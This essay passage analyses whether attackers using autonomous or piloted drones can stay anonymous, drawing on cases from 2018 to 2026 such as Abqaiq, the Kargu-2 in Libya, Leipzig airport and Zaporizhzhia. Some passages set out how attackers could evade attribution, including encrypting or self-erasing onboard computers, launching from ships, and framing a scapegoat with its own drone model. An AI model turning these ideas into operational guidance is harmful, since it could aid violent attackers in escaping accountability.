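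A weaker treaty might leave more of the problem in place. In late 2019, Tegmark invited supporters and opponents of autonomous weapons to his house in Boston, where they discussed banning only the small ones. The St Petersburg Declaration of 1868, which outlawed exploding projectiles below 400 grams, provided a precedent. Russell writes in *Banning Lethal Autonomous Weapons* that such a compromise would be better than nothing but that a black market would probably emerge, and black-market dealers don't report large orders.

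### Attackers who want something

Most attackers want something from the victim, and they can't get it without revealing who they are. Thomas Schelling distinguished between taking something by force and coercing its owner into giving it up. Coercion works only if the victim knows what the attacker wants and believes that giving in will end the violence. An anonymous attacker can send a demand, but he will struggle to convince anyone that he carried out the last attack or controls the next one.

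Russell made much the same point about war in the 2021 podcast, saying that soldiers would describe its purpose as "to get another entity to do what you want", preferably without killing anyone. He then imagined a swarm taking control of a city the size of New York by killing a few selected people as a demonstration and staying to intimidate the rest. Such an attack could not be anonymous for long, because an occupier has to give orders. Deterrence also requires others to know who owns the swarm, since they cannot be afraid of provoking an unknown owner. Kallenborn, in a study for a US Air Force research centre, judged that swarms would probably make a poor strategic deterrent.

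Motive and timing can also give an attacker away. The reporter for Breaking Defense imagined mini-drones, hidden in containers of Chinese imports, killing US government employees on their doorsteps the day before China invades Taiwan. The invasion would make China the obvious suspect by the next morning, even if no serial number linked it to the drones. But a day of confusion might be all that the invader wanted, so anonymity can be useful even if it lasts only hours.

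Guesses based on motive can also be wrong. When several governments have a reason to want someone dead, motive doesn't narrow the list much. A clever attacker will also strike when suspicion will fall on someone else, or pose as a likely culprit, as the Russian hackers did at the Winter Olympics.

Some attackers have no demands. An assassin's employer benefits from the death itself, whether or not anyone knows who ordered it, and Kallenborn's study found that swarms could be useful for assassination in some contexts. Sabotage also does its damage even if nobody claims the attack. In the podcast, Kallenborn worried about chemical plants, where a small explosive charge could release something much more dangerous.

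An attacker who hopes to start a war between two other countries needs more than anonymity, because the victim must also blame the intended scapegoat. Kallenborn raised the assassination of Archduke Franz Ferdinand when he discussed what might follow if an out-of-control drone killed a political leader. Someone could carry out such a killing deliberately, using the model of drone that the scapegoat normally uses. The debris, which Kallenborn expects to help investigators, could then mislead them.

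## What real drone attacks show about finding the attacker

The eight attacks below took place between 2018 and 2026, and in most of them people chose the exact target. They show what evidence drones leave behind and what governments do with it. They can't show how often attackers stay hidden, because an attack gets onto a list like this only after investigators or journalists have learned a good deal about it.

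| Attack | Control | Claims and denials | Who blamed whom, and when | Main evidence | Response |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Russian bases in Syria, January 2018 | Pre-programmed | No recognised claim | Russia blamed rebels in Idlib within days | Captured drones and their stored data | Strike on a drone workshop within a week |
| Saudi oil plants, September 2019 | Pre-programmed drones, with cruise missiles | Houthis claimed it; Iran denied it | The United States blamed Iran the same day | Debris, range | Sanctions, no open military retaliation |
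| Retreating forces in Libya, 2020 | Disputed | Turkish officials denied autonomous use | A UN panel named the users and supplier about a year later | Confidential sources, UN reporting, published research | Finding that Turkey broke an arms embargo |
| Home of Iraq's prime minister, November 2021 | Not public | No claim; militias denied it | Unnamed officials blamed Iran-backed militias within days | Officials' accounts | None in public |
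| Russian air bases, June 2025 | Remotely piloted | Ukraine claimed it the same day | No dispute | Ukraine's own account and video | Heavy strikes on Ukraine within days |
| Tanker *Arctic Metagaz*, March 2026 | Sea drone, probably piloted | Ukraine did not answer reporters' questions | Russia blamed Ukraine and Britain that month | Unnamed Libyan sources | Hard to separate from the wider war |
| Petrol station in Zaporizhzhia, July 2026 | Autonomous in the last stage | No known claim | Ukraine blamed Russia; details of the autonomy followed in August | Wreckage, onboard computer, code | Hard to separate from the wider war |
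| Leipzig airport, August 2026 | Remotely piloted | Russia denied it | Germany blamed Russia after four weeks | DNA, police and intelligence findings | Closure of a consulate and a cultural centre, tighter visa checks |

### What investigators learn from a drone

In January 2018, 13 small drones attacked Russia's air base at Khmeimim in Syria and its naval base at Tartus. Russia's defence ministry said its forces shot down seven and took control of the other six, three of which landed intact. The drones had used satellite navigation to fly to coordinates stored in their memory. The ministry said its technicians used the stored data to trace the launch to a rebel-held village in Idlib province, and within a week it announced that it had destroyed a workshop there.

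The ministry was less convincing about who had backed the rebels. It argued that only a technically advanced country could have supplied the know-how, and hinted at the United States. The Pentagon replied that anyone could buy such equipment. President Putin said he knew who had paid for the attack but named nobody. The data pointed to a launch site, and from there to whoever controlled the village, but not to whoever ordered the attack.

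Russell says that communication links can be traced, but they are only one kind of evidence about the attacker. A drone without a link has to carry its instructions on board, and if it comes down intact, the defender may be able to read them.

An attack on the Saudi oil plants at Abqaiq and Khurais on 14 September 2019 temporarily halved Saudi oil production. Most of the weapons that hit the plants did not come down intact. The Houthis, the Iran-allied rebels who control much of Yemen, quickly claimed responsibility. The United States, European powers and Saudi Arabia dismissed the claim and blamed Iran, which denied involvement, according to a Reuters report in Daily Sabah (2020).

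Iranian parts alone could not identify the attacker, because the Houthis used weapons much like Iran's. The weapons' range was stronger evidence. According to USIP's *U.N. Report*, UN experts who monitored sanctions on Yemen found that the weapons could not have reached the plants from Houthi territory. The National adds that they approached from the north, whereas a launch from Yemen would have brought them from the south. Direction is easier to fake than range, since a drone can fly around its target and attack from behind. That detour makes the flight longer, so it cannot explain how a weapon reached a target beyond its range.

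The experts had shown that the Houthis probably didn't carry out the attack, but they did not blame Iran, and naming the attacker was not part of their job. Another UN team examined the debris and compared it with weapons that the United States had seized off Yemen. In June 2020, nine months after the attack, Secretary-General António Guterres reported that the drones, or parts of them, were "of Iranian origin", according to The National. Iran's UN mission rejected the findings, saying that the UN lacked the expertise and had relied partly on American seizures, Gulf Business reported. Even if Guterres was right about where the weapons came from, that does not establish who launched them or on whose orders.

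The UN Panel of Experts on Libya (2021), which monitored the arms embargo there, constantly faced this gap. It warned readers not to assume that the country that made a weapon had helped smuggle it. Iranian-made anti-aircraft missiles, for example, had reached the government in Tripoli, but the panel thought it highly probable that Turkey had supplied them. For two drones, a Polish-designed Warmate that circles until it finds a target and a Chinese model that anyone can buy, the panel could identify the model but not the supplier or the user. These cases support Russell's comparison with mortar bombs, though autonomy played no part in hiding the users.

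### From the drone to the people who sent it

The Leipzig case shows that police can get much further when they have evidence besides the drone itself. On the evening of 4 August 2026, a drone carrying explosives hit the wing of a Ukrainian An-124 cargo plane at Leipzig/Halle airport. The detonator failed, and a bus driver found the drone on the ground several hours later. According to The Insider's *Suspect in Leipzig airport sabotage reportedly linked to Russian military intelligence* (2026), the attackers had planned to use three drones, but two were destroyed during take-off.

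The best-documented physical clue was DNA on the antenna that the attackers had used to control the drones. It matched Finnish and Lithuanian police records of a Belarusian man, who was also a suspect in the burning of a hardware store in Poland in 2024. Investigators believed that a second suspect had prepared the operation. German agencies believed he was an officer of the GRU, Russia's military intelligence service. He had flown into Berlin from Turkey and left for Serbia.

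Journalists then looked for the people above him. *The GRU's dud drone* (Dobrokhotov and Grozev, 2026), a joint investigation with *Der Spiegel*, describes phone billing records showing that a Russian arms dealer called this second man three weeks before the attack. The dealer had been seen walking through Moscow in January with a GRU colonel. The reporters regard this as direct proof that the GRU organised the attack. The call and the walk show that the men knew each other, but not what they discussed, so the evidence is weaker for the people higher in the chain than for those below them.

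This case partly supports Russell's point about links. An autonomous drone needs no control antenna, and without the antenna the police might never have found the DNA. But the attackers would still have had to enter Germany, get hold of the explosives and set up the drones within reach of the airport. Border and phone records would have been just as useful.

Investigators sometimes cannot tell where a drone came from. One hit the chimney of the Auvere power plant in Estonia and exploded, and in October 2026 prosecutors closed the case because they could not establish its origin. The state prosecutor said that too little of the drone had survived, according to Daily Baltic's *Probe finds no evidence of deliberate attack in Auvere drone incident* (2026). The drone may have been a stray. Investigators had no grounds to think that anyone had attacked Estonia on purpose, and the security service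 expected similar incidents for as long as Russia's war in Ukraine went on. Kallenborn expects debris to help investigators, but this case shows that too little of it may survive.

Drones that leave no debris are even harder to trace. In September 2025, drone sightings closed Copenhagen airport for almost four hours. Denmark's prime minister would not rule out Russia, Russia denied any involvement, and nobody shot a drone down. A later report, described in *Russia waged a drone campaign in Europe* (Burrows, 2026), concluded that Russia had probably launched drones over Europe from "shadow ships", disrupting civilian aviation and testing NATO's air defences. If so, the ships had sailed away before anyone could search them. A ship can hide the launch of a piloted or pre-programmed drone as easily as that of an autonomous one.

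### Attacks by weapons that chose their own targets

Three reported uses of autonomous weapons are closer to what Russell had in mind. In each, outsiders found it easier to tell which side had attacked than whether the weapon had chosen its own target.

In the best-known case, in Libya in 2020, forces of the UN-recognised government in Tripoli pursued the retreating troops of Khalifa Haftar, a rival commander. The UN panel wrote that drones and "lethal autonomous weapons systems such as the STM Kargu-2" had hunted down the troops, and that these systems "were programmed to attack targets without requiring data connectivity" to an operator. It named Turkey as the supplier. The panel gave little technical detail and based this part of its report on confidential military sources, UN reporting, published research and social media.

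Turkish officials disputed that the drone acted autonomously. Ismail Demir, the head of Turkey's defence procurement agency, accepted that the technology existed but said that a person gave the final order and controlled the drone's flight to the target, according to TurDef's *Demir Denies UN Report*. The chief executive of STM, the manufacturer, said that an operator had to press a button and could still call off the attack, The EurAsian Times reported. Both men had an interest in denying autonomy, but STM's advertisers also had an interest in making the drone sound advanced.

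Independent experts could not settle whether the Kargu-2 had picked its own targets either. *Libya, The Use of Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems*, a teaching case by Rešlová published by the Red Cross, reprints an article in which Kallenborn and Jack McDonald of King's College London read the panel's words differently. Kallenborn thought the panel had strongly implied that machine learning picked the targets. McDonald replied that the Kargu-2 could work that way but that outsiders did not necessarily know whether it had. He added that howitzers and long-range missiles had been firing in the same battle, making it hard to tell which weapon had caused which deaths. Kallenborn agreed that a Kargu-2 looks the same whether or not it is picking its own targets. UNIDIR's *Libya's UAV Strike Should Galvanize Efforts to Do Something About Autonomous Weapons* warns that even taking a drone apart won't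 always show what it can do.

In the second case, outsiders only heard two years later that the drones had been autonomous. Small Wars Journal's *Line Crossed?* (2026) summarises a *New Scientist* report in which a Ukrainian manufacturer confirmed that ten quadcopters had flown towards the front near Bakhmut with instructions to destroy anything they found. They killed two Russian soldiers. The main evidence is the manufacturer's account. If it is accurate, the Russians could easily have guessed that the drones were Ukrainian, but might not have known that no pilot was watching.

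The third attack left better evidence. On 6 July 2026 a small Russian Molniya drone heading for a petrol station in Zaporizhzhia, in south-eastern Ukraine, crashed into a wall and killed a 19-year-old student and two men. According to *A drone killed three Ukrainians. It was guided entirely by AI* (Kramer, 2026), people had programmed the drone to fly to the station, but it was meant to pick its own exact target there, most likely the propane tanks. One Ukrainian expert still called it a "preprogrammed tool", because its makers had trained it to look for specific objects. It was somewhere between a pre-programmed drone and the hunters Russell described to the Dutch committee.

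The drones had cameras but no antennas, and Meduza's *NYT* (2026) notes that none of the six or so in the group was transmitting. Investigators therefore had no radio signal to trace to a pilot. Inside the drones, they found a Jetson Orin, a small computer made by the American company Nvidia. Ukrainian officials said the one in the fatal drone was not encrypted, so investigators could read its terrain images and the code that showed what it had learned to attack. This probably told them more about the attackers' intentions than a piloted drone would have. An attacker could hide most of this information by encrypting the computer or making it erase itself.

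The computer was of little use for finding the buyer. Nvidia confirmed the model from photographs. It said that it sold these computers to students, developers and start-ups, but not in Russia, and that they were widely available through resellers. They cost a few hundred dollars. Russell's point about weapons that anyone can buy applies to components too.

The evidence calls for some caution because it comes largely from Ukrainian officials, whose country is a party to the war. The two drones they showed reporters had failed to explode, so neither was the one that killed the three people. But Nvidia's confirmation and the reporters' photographs support the claim that Russia was using such drones in the city, where Ukraine says the tests began in May.

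None of the three attacks was anonymous in the sense that matters for deterrence, because they took place in open wars, where the victims hardly needed forensics to know who had attacked them. The attacker would be much harder to identify after an unclaimed killing in a country at peace.

### Claims, denials and silence

Ukraine's attack on Russian air bases on 1 June 2025 was a closely guarded secret until the launch. Ukrainian agents hid drones in lorries. The Russian drivers hired to take the lorries close to the bases seem not to have known about the cargo. Pilots then steered the drones to parked bombers. Ukraine announced the operation the same day and released video, because it wanted both Russia and its own allies to know who had done it.

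Ukraine seems to decide case by case whether to claim an attack. In December 2025, its security service released a video of an attack on the tanker *Qendil* and stressed that the attack was its first in the Mediterranean, according to The Maritime Executive's *Libya Resumes Monitoring Arctic Metagaz as Report Details Ukrainian Attack*. Three months later, a sea drone hit the *Arctic Metagaz*, a Russian gas carrier bound for Egypt. Moscow accused Ukraine and the British security services of attacking it from the Libyan coast. Libyan sources told the French broadcaster RFI that the weapon was a Magura V5, a Ukrainian sea drone, but neither Kyiv nor the Libyan government answered RFI's questions, Euronews (2026) reported.

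If the Libyan sources are right, Libya's government had let foreign agents launch weapons from its shore, and an open claim would have embarrassed it. That may explain the silence better than a wish to hide the attacker from Russia, which had already decided who was responsible. The accusation against Britain is a reminder that governments can blame an enemy because it suits them. The available evidence for a Ukrainian drone doesn't show that British officers helped.

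A false claim of responsibility by another group can protect an attacker better than silence. The Houthis claimed responsibility for the Abqaiq attack, and if Iran was responsible, their claim made its role easier to deny. Western governments did not believe the claim, but the UN experts took almost four months to conclude that it was implausible. In the model by Baliga and colleagues, an attacker benefits when the signal points to somebody else, and the Houthis' own claim would have been such a signal.

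### When the victim knows and does little

After Abqaiq, President Trump wrote that the United States was "locked and loaded depending on verification". His secretary of state had already blamed Iran. Within a week the United States imposed sanctions on Iran's central bank and announced it would send more troops to the region, but it did not openly strike back. Trump may have wanted better evidence, or he may have wanted to avoid a war and found the lack of verification convenient. Outsiders can't tell which, so they could easily mistake reluctance to retaliate for a failure to identify the attacker.

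The attempt to kill Iraq's prime minister is a clearer case of reluctance to name an attacker. On 7 November 2021, drones carrying explosives attacked Mustafa al-Kadhimi's home in Baghdad and wounded several of his guards. Nobody claimed the attack. Suspicion fell on Iran-backed militias, whose political allies had just lost seats in an election and were disputing the result. Unnamed officials soon told reporters that one of these militias was responsible, which the militias denied. Kadhimi said he knew the attackers well and would expose them, but his government accused nobody when it presented its preliminary findings three weeks later. The militias had thousands of armed men and were part of the state's own security forces, so a public accusation might have started a battle in the capital. Russell thought an untraceable weapon would matter most in this kind of attack, where a drone is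 sent to kill one politician, but here the attackers apparently escaped punishment even though their target believed he knew who they were.

On 1 September 2026, four weeks after the Leipzig attack, German Interior Minister Alexander Dobrindt said that police work, the pattern of the attack and intelligence together showed that Russia was responsible. RTL's *Drohnenanschlagsversuch auf Leipziger Flughafen* (2026) reports that the government withheld its concrete evidence to avoid harming the investigation. The public therefore had weaker evidence than the government did, at least until newspapers obtained the files. Governments could also be holding unpublished evidence about other attacks that look unsolved.

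The punishment was mild for an attempt to blow up an aircraft that had recently carried ammunition. Höller (2026) reports in *German government blames Russia for Leipzig airport drone attack with explosives* that Germany closed Russia's consulate in Bonn, ended the leases of its cultural centre in Berlin and promised stricter checks on Russian travellers. Putin accused Berlin of falsifying the evidence. Russia then shut the German cultural institutes on its territory and withdrew its consent for Germany's consulate in St Petersburg. Höller notes that tit-for-tat expulsions have often worked in Russia's favour because it has more diplomats to lose. In the deterrence condition, the chances of identification and of a response were both high this time, but the penalty was low, so an untraceable weapon would have spared Russia little more than the loss of a consulate and a cultural centre.
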